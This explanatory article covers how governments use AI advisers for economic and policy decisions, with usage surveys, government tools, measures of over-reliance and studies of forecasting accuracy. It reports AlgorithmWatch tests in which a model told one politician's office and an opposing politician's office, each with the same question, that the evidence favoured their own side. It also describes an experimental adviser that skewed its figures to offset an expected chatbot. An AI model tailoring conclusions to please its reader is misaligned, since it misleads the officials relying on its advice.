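# Relying on AI Advisers for Economic and Policy Decisions

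## How AI systems came to advise governments

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a language model, whose output informs a decision that a person or official body formally makes. Ministers, legislators, their staff and central banks now ask such systems questions that they once asked only civil servants, economists, lobbyists and search engines. They ask what the evidence on a policy shows, what the options are, and sometimes what to do.

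Finance ministries and central banks have run computer models of the economy for decades. Economists had to build each model, and they could use it only for questions that fitted its equations. A language model takes a question in ordinary words, on almost any subject, and returns a page of prose that reads like a briefing. The public got easy access to one when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials started using it too, and governments then introduced their own rules and tools.

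### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. To answer a question, the program calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the process. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, describes the models behind its own chatbot in much the same way. Newer models often write out pages of working before they reply, and many can search the web or a set of files, but they still generate the reply by repeating this step.

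A model's advice depends mostly on its training. The model first learns from a body of text, so if economists have studied a policy heavily in America and hardly anywhere else, its answers about that policy will tend to reflect American evidence. The developer then fine-tunes the model. People or other models grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Fine-tuning largely determines how readily a model recommends something and how many caveats it adds.

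The company that runs the chatbot also adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, to the start of every conversation. Users usually don't see these instructions, which might require short answers or neutrality on party politics. A department that builds a tool on a company's model can add further instructions. The user's prompt comes last and consists of the question and any documents and background the user pastes in.

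The same question can get different answers from an AI system for several reasons. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, so identical prompts can produce different texts and, on a close question, different conclusions. Companies also replace their models every few months. Small changes of wording matter too, sometimes in ways few people would guess. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small-scale tests by the German and Swiss campaign group, using the kind of prompts officials might write. The testers asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when they attributed the argument to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when they attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, because the output treated a pro-nuclear statement from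 that group as implausible. Many human readers would instead find the argument stronger if it came from an opponent of nuclear power.

### From a prompt to a minister's desk

Suppose a finance minister wants to know by Thursday whether to cut the sales tax on food. This case is invented, but its steps match uses that governments describe. A junior official preparing the minister's briefing asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence on whether the cut would help poor households. That question is narrower than the minister's because it leaves out whether the same money would help more as a cash payment, so the summary will cover cash payments only if the model happens to include them.

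The AI system writes a page and a half that covers some studies and omits others. The tax cut on food looks fair if the answer opens with the large share of income that poor households spend on food, and wasteful if it opens with the fact that rich households spend more money on food and so would receive more of the tax cut. Both statements are true, so an official who checked the page for errors would find none.

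Next the official attaches forty pages of studies and asks for a summary. The summary includes an estimate of how much of an earlier tax cut shops passed on to customers, but omits that the estimate comes from one country in one unusual year. The official then asks for a redraft as a briefing note with a recommendation and two alternatives, which leaves no room for a fourth option. A head of unit checks the note for tone and mistakes but has not seen the first answer or the studies. The minister gets a single page and picks an option.

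Telling a model who will read a note can change what it writes, and guidance for civil servants often recommends adding such context. In another test, AlgorithmWatch had a model answer two invented emails about AI regulation. One, written as if from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, raised concerns about market power. The other, written as if from the office of Friedrich Merz, on the centre-right, raised concerns about burdens on business. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's favoured caution, each with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch does not claim to know how often this happens, and similar swaps in other prompts did not have the same effect.

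Officials working without a chatbot also choose what to include, what to omit and what to put first, using a search engine and whatever the department wrote last time. AI changes who knows what was left out. An official who has read the studies can tell the minister why the note omits cash payments, while one who received a finished selection may not know there was anything to ask. There is also no neutral setting that would remove the problem. Leam (2026) recounts in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that the Cambridge researchers Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of reading documents with a model and found no technical criterion for choosing among them.

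Ministers can receive AI advice without using a chatbot themselves. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reported that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister used one for official business, while the government said AI tools supported the work the two ministers directed.

People outside government can hardly see how AI advice reaches officials. In April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the Trump administration's new tariff rates, and noticed that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that nobody can prove the connection. The formula was simple enough that an official could have come up with it without AI.

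### How many policymakers use AI

The most direct data on policymakers' use of AI comes from Penta Group, an American consultancy that tracks policymakers' opinions for corporate clients. It surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff between 3 February and 20 April 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and about the same share as for experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies (42%) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%).

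The 27% figure counts people who say that AI informs their view. It does not measure how much their views changed, whether the advice was good, or whether it changed any vote or rule. Someone could answer yes because a chatbot confirmed what they already thought. The question probably also misses a good deal of indirect use, since a legislator who reads a staff memo drafted with a chatbot can honestly answer no. The sample is a little broader than the headline suggests, because Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) lists "key opinion formers" among the respondents, alongside people in government.

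The gap between the 60% who use AI daily and the 27% whose perspective it informs suggests that many users see it as a tool for finding and writing things, not as a source of opinion. They may underestimate its influence on their views, because anyone who does background research with a chatbot gets the kind of selection that the junior official got.

Estimates of AI use among civil servants in general vary widely depending on the question asked. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) gives the highest figure here. Gallup polling reported in Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026) found that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024, and that only 21% used it frequently.

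The largest sample comes from Britain, where 343,961 civil servants answered the UK government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026). In the median organisation, 27% thought that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the science and technology department and 22% at the tax authority. This was the first edition of the survey to include questions about AI, according to Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026), so there is no trend yet.

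In *Using it, not trusting it*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports a small survey of 130 Scottish public servants in November 2026. AI was in everyday use among them, but they gave it an average of 4.5 out of 10 for trust.

### The tools governments built and bought

Britain began by building its own chatbot, Redbox, named after the red cases that carry ministers' papers. Computing's *Cabinet Office trials AI chatbot for civil service* described a plan for software that could search thousands of government documents and condense them into tailored briefings. While the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, Redbox gave staff there, in the science department (DSIT) and in the prime minister's office a secure way to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DSIT added as little as possible to these models, so the companies' training shaped the answers far more than the government did. A footer under each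 reply reminded users to check for mistakes, and they were entirely responsible for doing so.

Redbox reached 5,330 officials at its peak, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government stopped developing it after Microsoft and others began bundling similar assistants into software that departments already paid for. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains how the Department for Business and Trade turned the one surviving version into a set of narrower tools, including one that checks the argument and evidence in submissions to ministers. AI can thus be used both to draft a submission and to review it before it reaches a minister.

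Switzerland's GovGPT is a chatbot that runs on Llama, an open model from Meta. AlgorithmWatch found repeated mentions of the chatbot in the Swiss press but none on official government websites. PCtipp's *Effizienz der Bundesverwaltung durch Automatisierung und künstliche Intelligenz steigern* sets out government guidelines that include automating more of the consultations in which federal offices comment on one another's proposals. Rival offices normally use these consultations to point out what a draft has left out.

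Austria launched a separate tool, also called GovGPT, in July 2026. Officials can use it for drafts, summaries and first analyses. OTS's *Pröll* (2026) describes its aim as supporting more than 180,000 federal employees with secure AI. The tool currently runs on a model from the French company Mistral, though News.at's *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* reports that the government can change suppliers.

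American agencies have mostly bought commercial products. Google's Gemini is on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for more than three million users, according to *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026). *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation plans to go beyond summaries and use Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations. Growth has been uneven, with use concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

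### Why central banks hold back

Central banks use AI a great deal for analysis but much less for work close to decisions. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, a March 2026 survey by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, sorts most projects into economic analysis, forecasting, statistics and bank supervision. The central bank of the Philippines improved its inflation forecasts with indicators built from domestic news. The US Federal Reserve Board extracts information from banks' annual reports and financial statements. Newer methods are not always better, however, and Indonesia's central bank got good results on external debt from standard statistical techniques.

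Many of these projects use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a fixed collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Staff can restrict the collection to sources they have verified and trace a claim back to its page. This lowers the risk of fabricated claims but does not determine which retrieved passage comes first in the answer. Araujo and colleagues conclude that people often still have to verify the result.

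Caution about AI is clearest in the management of foreign reserves, where mistakes lose money immediately. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* cites a 2025 survey by the think tank in which 61% of central banks said AI was not yet meaningfully supporting their operations. The figure is a year old and the field moves fast, but the reasons for it remain. Reserve managers have to be ready for rare shocks, and they told OMFIF that AI tools often misread unusual situations. They also feared that a breach of reserves data would become a political problem. Worry about AI was greatest at the institutions that were furthest ahead in using it.

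### What officials hope to gain

Governments measure speed more than any other benefit. In a trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot across 12 British departments, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to figures given to the UK Parliament. In a survey of 6,439 staff, Japanese officials estimated that their government's system, Gennai, saved them about 1.83 hours a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

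Most such numbers are users' own estimates, and saving time does not necessarily lead to more or better work. The Department for Business and Trade ran a Copilot trial with 1,000 staff, and its *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* reported that 72% of respondents were satisfied. But the evaluators found only small time savings on most tasks and no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*.

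The breadth of material AI can cover is harder to measure and may matter more. Consult, a British government tool, sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The UK government reports that Consult's sorting matched at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. Consult's figure is higher partly because it had two chances to match. On a standard score of agreement, the gap is smaller, with Consult scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups and the groups scoring 0.74 against each other. Without such a tool, officials can often realistically read only a sample, or read everything months too late.

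Access to expertise appeals most to offices that have little of it. Austria expects 44% of its public employees to retire within thirteen years and plans to fill only half of the vacated posts, News.at reports. A British policy adviser quoted by Dennen and Chernbumroong valued the tool that checks ministerial submissions as "an independent pair of eyes". In Estonia, a member of the public used an AI-built error finder on legislation and found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider running such checks itself, Stokel-Walker writes.

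## What counts as relying too much on an adviser

Judging whether an office relies too much on an AI adviser requires a standard for comparison, because the office can't get speed or expertise from the adviser without relying on it to some degree. Officials who recheck every claim from scratch save no time, and those who know little about a subject can't recheck everything.

### Consulting, deferring and delegating

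The finance minister who must decide whether to cut the sales tax on food could consult an AI adviser, defer to it, or delegate to it. Consulting means reading its answer and weighing the reasons in it against other evidence. Deferring means adopting the conclusion because the adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons. Delegating means handing over the decision itself, for example by letting a system reset the tax rate every quarter without a person deciding each time.

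People often judge some parts of an adviser's case themselves and take other parts on trust. A minister might weigh the overall case for a tax cut carefully but trust an AI adviser's estimate of how much of the cut shops would pass on to customers. Ministers treat human sources the same way, and few recalculate the inflation rate that a statistics office publishes. So deference can be reasonable when the adviser is more accurate than the minister.

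Deferring to an adviser becomes delegating as the person in charge loses the ability or willingness to decide otherwise. A minister who signs every recommendation within a minute of receiving it is still the legal decision-maker, but has handed most of the decision to the adviser in practice. The signature still has some value, because the minister can refuse to sign and parliament can hold the minister responsible.

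### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following advice more than its quality warrants, especially when the advice is wrong. Under-reliance means following advice less than it warrants, for instance by rejecting good answers. Both depend on the adviser's quality, so accepting nearly everything could be too much with a poor adviser and about right with an excellent one.

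A single bad outcome rarely proves over-reliance. An adviser that is right nine times in ten is still wrong one time in ten, and an official who could not have spotted the error did nothing unreasonable by following the advice. Evidence of over-reliance has to come from many decisions, or from warning signs the official could have seen at the time.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to overlook or discount evidence against it. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025), quoted by AlgorithmWatch, describes two forms of it in policy evaluation. In an error of commission, the evaluator acts on a wrong finding and sidelines evidence against it, such as reports from local experts. In an error of omission, the evaluator misses a problem or doesn't look for alternatives because they assume the system must be right.

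In the food tax case, an official commits an error of commission by putting the chatbot's estimate in the briefing even though a tax office memo in the same folder gives a much lower figure. The official commits an error of omission if the summary leaves out cash payments and the official relies on it without looking further. Omissions are harder to catch, because a colleague can question a wrong figure but not an option that nobody wrote down. A minister who trusts a senior civil servant too much can make both errors.

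### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

When the question has a number for an answer, psychologists measure reliance with the weight of advice. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate, and calculate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an official expects the economy to grow by 2.0% next year, an AI adviser forecasts 3.0%, and the official settles on 2.6%. The official has moved 0.6 of the 1.0 percentage points between the two forecasts, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the official kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the official adopted the adviser's. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Such advice can still matter a good deal by making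 the official more confident.

The weight of advice shows how much someone moved. It doesn't show how much they should have moved, which depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a decision-maker who weights each source by its perceived precision, and the same arithmetic gives a benchmark if one puts in the real precision. Provided that the two estimates have unrelated errors and neither leans consistently high or low, the best weight is

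$$w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the typical size of the official's own error and $\sigma_A$ that of the adviser's. If the official's forecasts typically miss by 1 point and the adviser's by half a point, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The official who moved by 0.6 then relied too little. If the adviser typically misses by 1.5 points, the best weight falls to about 0.31 and the same move was far too large. In practice an office may have only a handful of past forecasts from which to estimate either error, and none at all from a model that its supplier released last month.

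### When checking an adviser improves on following it

Many questions have a yes or no for an answer, so there is no distance to measure. Suppose an adviser answers 100 such questions and gets 90 right. An official reviews every answer, with these results:

| | Official accepts | Official rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Adviser wrong (10) | 5 | 5 |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the official is right on 81 + 5 = 86 questions, four fewer than if they had accepted every answer unread. The official relied too much on the AI when accepting five wrong answers and too little when rejecting nine right ones, so a complaint that the official "trusts AI too much" would be only partly true.

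Starting from the adviser's score makes the general condition plain. Review takes away the right answers that the official overrides and adds the errors that the official catches, which here gives 90 − 9 + 5 = 86. It beats always following only if the errors caught outnumber the right answers overridden. To put this in rates, let $p$ be the adviser's accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches and $o$ the share of right answers that the reviewer overrides. Review helps when

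$$(1-p)\,c > p\,o, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{c}{o} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to score higher than by accepting every answer. The official in the example rejected half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, a ratio of only five. The same rejection rates would help a lot with a weaker adviser. If it were right on only 60 of the 100 questions, the official would keep 54 of those right answers and catch 20 of the 40 errors, scoring 74. With an adviser that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio rises to 99, and few reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones that well.

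Two things complicate the verdict. First, an official who would have scored 75 alone still gained 11 points by using the adviser, even imperfectly. Second, the count treats all questions as equally important. If the five errors the official caught were about the national budget and the nine good answers the official overrode were about parking fees, the review was well worth doing.

### How doctors used flawed advice on sepsis

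Real decisions usually offer more than two options, so a person can reject bad advice and still choose badly, or take something useful from it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure.

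The adviser was a model for ranking treatments, not a chatbot. It compared each patient with 100 similar past patients and ranked treatments by how many of those patients had died in hospital. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers picked six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. They had five sepsis experts rate every treatment beforehand and counted the top-rated ones as optimal. Each physician decided four to six cases and saw advice on all but one.

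Physicians who saw a single treatment recommended by the model chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians deciding without advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, as one would expect from over-reliance.

Yet the physicians' decisions were much better than the advice. Always following it would have produced an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, while the physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time. Many adapted weak advice, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, the share choosing a treatment one step away from it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and when the advice was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Classifying advice only as "followed" or "ignored" would have counted all these physicians as ignoring it. A few physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed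 with made them think harder about the patient.

Advice did not clearly improve the physicians' choices. Without it, they chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and the difference between that and the 56.3% with a single recommendation could be due to chance. The format of the advice did matter. Physicians shown two or three options to consider chose optimally 47.9% of the time. Those shown options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those given a single recommendation. When the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment dropped from 15.5% to 4.1%.

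The physicians' failure to tell good advice from bad probably applies to policy more than their skill in correcting bad advice does. More than nine in ten had at least five years of experience in intensive care, and they knew what similar treatments would do. A minister new to a department often doesn't know what the alternatives close to the recommended option would do. Some economic decisions have obvious alternatives, such as raising interest rates by a quarter point instead of a half, and an experienced committee might adapt advice on these much as the physicians did. The physicians also chose from a fixed grid of options, with no live patient, and took a median of 106 seconds per case. Their answers could be compared with a panel's ratings, which are seldom available for policy questions.

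### How forecasters weighed competing advisers

Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment closer to the work of a government office. As part of a university course, 69 people played a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. In each of 32 rounds, they read some background, made a forecast, had the chance to see advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance and used no live AI.

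With one adviser at a time, the average weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds with each adviser, they got 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively. The figures differ partly because fitting gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Somebody who moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 units away in one round, and 80 units toward advice that is 100 units away in another, has an average weight of 0.5 but a fitted weight of about 0.79.

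The choice of measure reverses the ranking, with the human expert first by one and the city's AI system first by the other. The ranges of uncertainty around the fitted weights also overlap widely. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that people rely more on a number because it is labeled as coming from an AI. It also doesn't establish over-reliance on any of the advisers, which would require comparing the weights with each adviser's accuracy. Final forecasts were more accurate than first ones throughout, with the average error falling from 69.4 to 45.6 in the opening set of rounds, but some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the forecast.

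When both AI systems gave advice, participants put a weight of 0.37 on the city's system, 0.28 on the personal assistant and 0.35 on their own first forecast. The weight on their own forecast was the same when they could consult only the city's system. Adding the personal assistant therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the city's system but not that of participants' own judgement, although the tasks differed between rounds and everyone did them in the same order.

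Small obstacles also affected whether people consulted an adviser. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's number. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds. An average weight of advice calculated only from people who saw the advice does not measure this part of reliance.

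The main question in the research was what an adviser should do when it expects its client to ask a chatbot too. Suppose a finance ministry believes growth will be 2.0%, expects the chatbot to answer 3.0%, and knows that the minister will average the two figures. If the ministry reports 1.0%, the minister arrives at the right figure. But if the minister never consults the chatbot, the same report leaves the minister's estimate a full point too low. In the model, the adviser can correct perfectly if it knows whether the client will ask the chatbot, and the damage is greatest at some intermediate probability that the client will ask. When the city's system was made to skew its numbers in this way, the average error was 24.9, against 30.3 with unskewed advice, but the difference could be due to chance. A minister's undisclosed use of a chatbot could therefore distort the advice the minister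 gets from people.

These results apply most directly to forecasts of growth, inflation or the take-up of a benefit, which have numerical answers that eventually become known. They apply much less to decisions such as whether to cut a tax, where officials may disagree about aims as well as effects. The participants also learned the true outcome soon after each forecast, and immediately in most rounds, whereas officials may wait years to find out whether a policy worked and may have changed jobs by then.

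### Leaders who talk to chatbots

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, drew criticism in 2025 for admitting that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, objected that voters expect leaders to make judgement calls, not outsource decisions to algorithms. Tavares runs a company that sells AI analysis of policy and argues for purpose-built tools over general chatbots. The phrase "second opinion" implies that Kristersson had an opinion before asking, which, if accurate, makes this fairly careful consulting. Whether he relied on ChatGPT too much depends on how often its answers changed his opinion and whether the changes were improvements, and his admission doesn't show either.

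Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, is harder to judge. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch recounts that he dictates unstructured ideas, asks the chatbot to order them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times. Hours of use don't measure reliance, and someone who reflects between rounds may be weighing reasons more thoroughly than a colleague who glances at one answer and copies it. But the weight of advice can't be calculated here, because Wildberger consults the chatbot before he has a settled first view. The more likely risk is an error of omission, in which an idea that neither he nor the chatbot raised in the first round never gets into the structure.

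Outsiders can't check any of this. When AlgorithmWatch requested the minister's prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. That reply is compatible with his statement that he used them to structure his thoughts only if doing so isn't part of a minister's job, which is hard to believe when his job includes thinking about digital policy.

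Britain came closest to disclosing the evidence needed to judge reliance. After a request from *New Scientist*, the government released seven prompts that Peter Kyle had given ChatGPT as technology secretary. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The question about businesses matters more than the request for a definition, because the causes ChatGPT gives could shape which remedies a department considers. But the prompts show only what Kyle asked. Telling whether he consulted ChatGPT or deferred to it would require knowing his views before and after he read its answers. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

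A government spokesperson, speaking about Kyle's successor and the AI minister, told Tech.eu that ministers focus on steering the work and "making the final decisions". That rules out delegation but leaves open how much ministers defer to an adviser when they decide.

### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go as far as delegation. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) described its main function as managing and awarding all public contracts, which would make the process "100% free of corruption". A system that awards contracts meets the definition of delegation if no person makes a choice after its output.

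Rama has also described a much smaller role. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data quickly. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that Diella, which began as a chatbot in January 2025, would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders.

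The government's own announcements also describe the work as still to come. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that Diella will oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while people will still make the decisions. He says the government is ready to start building the new procurement system. In another undated announcement, the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

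On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul parts of the decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up Diella, the virtual minister. The court held that AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Its full reasoning, released on 9 November, was that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power in law, according to the summary in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two dissenting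 judges would have struck the provisions down.

The ruling settles who is responsible for a contract, but it can't determine how much that official will defer to Diella. If Diella one day ranks the bids and an official approves the top one every time, Albania will have come very close to delegating the decision, even though the official formally makes it. An official who overrules the ranking might be correcting a mistake, but might also be doing a friend a favour, which Diella was brought in to prevent.

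Taking officials out of the decision also moves trust to whoever builds and runs the system. El País reports that anti-corruption prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders.

### The tariff formula

The American tariffs of April 2025 are the most consequential case and the least certain, since nobody has shown that an official got the formula behind them from a chatbot. If officials devised the formula themselves, they did not rely on an AI adviser. If someone found it through a chatbot and adopted it after weighing its faults, they consulted the chatbot, even if the result was poor. If someone copied it because the chatbot had supplied it, they deferred to the chatbot.

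That last case would also be an odd example of automation bias because, according to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried numerous risks. An official who took the formula and dropped the warnings would have relied too much on the first and too little on the second. We can't tell from the tariffs which of these things happened, because all three histories lead to the same rates, but we might be able to tell from the officials' prompts and early drafts.

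## Should a decision-maker defer to a more accurate adviser?

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told bankers and regulators that he worried about people misusing AI, losing control of it, or coming to depend on its advice. He found the last possibility harder to imagine because nobody in it means any harm. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he asks what happens if the US president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" and can't really understand it either. Altman said that following the recommendation might be right in each individual case, but society would have handed much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand.

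Altman compared this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a person picking from a computer's suggested moves could beat either a person or a computer playing alone. This lasted for years, not the two or three months Altman described. In 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament for teams of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. But Altman is right that computers eventually became so good that the person "only made it worse".

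Chess players agree on what counts as winning, though, and they learn the result within hours. To see whether a president or minister is in the same position, it helps to split the argument for deference into its premises:

1. The adviser is more accurate than the decision-maker on this question.
2. The decision-maker can know that.
3. The question is one of fact.
4. The adviser's aims are sound.
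5. The decision-maker can stop deferring if any of this changes.

If all five hold, a decision-maker who refuses to defer is choosing a worse answer just to have produced it personally. Ministers already accept this reasoning when they take the inflation rate from a statistics office. Altman does not always accept it, though. He told the same audience that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he would not entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor involved.

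### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments, in which entrants give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

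The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome 70% and giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, roughly the difference between 70% and 57%.

Four of the ten professional forecasters beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. In a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

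The bots that win forecasting tournaments also differ from the chatbot an official is likely to use. The winning systems typically combine several models and run many searches. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, they trailed the professionals by 12 points. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

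ForecastBench, a separate ongoing test, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, but the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on this 2024 baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Its other argument, that Metaculus professionals lead the bots by a large margin, no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons.

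All these studies compare AI with the best available human forecasters, whom few ministers can consult. Philip Tetlock followed 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that most did little better than simple rules such as predicting no change. So a good AI forecaster is probably more accurate than the minister and most of the minister's staff on questions such as whether inflation will be above 3% in December.

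### Whether that skill extends to the effects of a policy

Ministers mostly need a different kind of prediction, one about a policy's effects. A minister considering a cut in the sales tax on food wants to know how prices would differ with and without the cut, but only one of those futures will happen.

An Astral Codex Ten post distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of high food prices next year if the government cuts food taxes. That chance may be high only because governments tend to cut food taxes when prices are already rising. A causal forecast estimates the difference the cut itself would make. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts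 at the institute expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

Nobody can check a causal forecast directly, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about running a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. Lenders have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they see how a loan performed at the interest rate they charged but not how it would have performed at another. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to estimate those missing outcomes, and warns that the best model for prediction may not be the best for estimating them.

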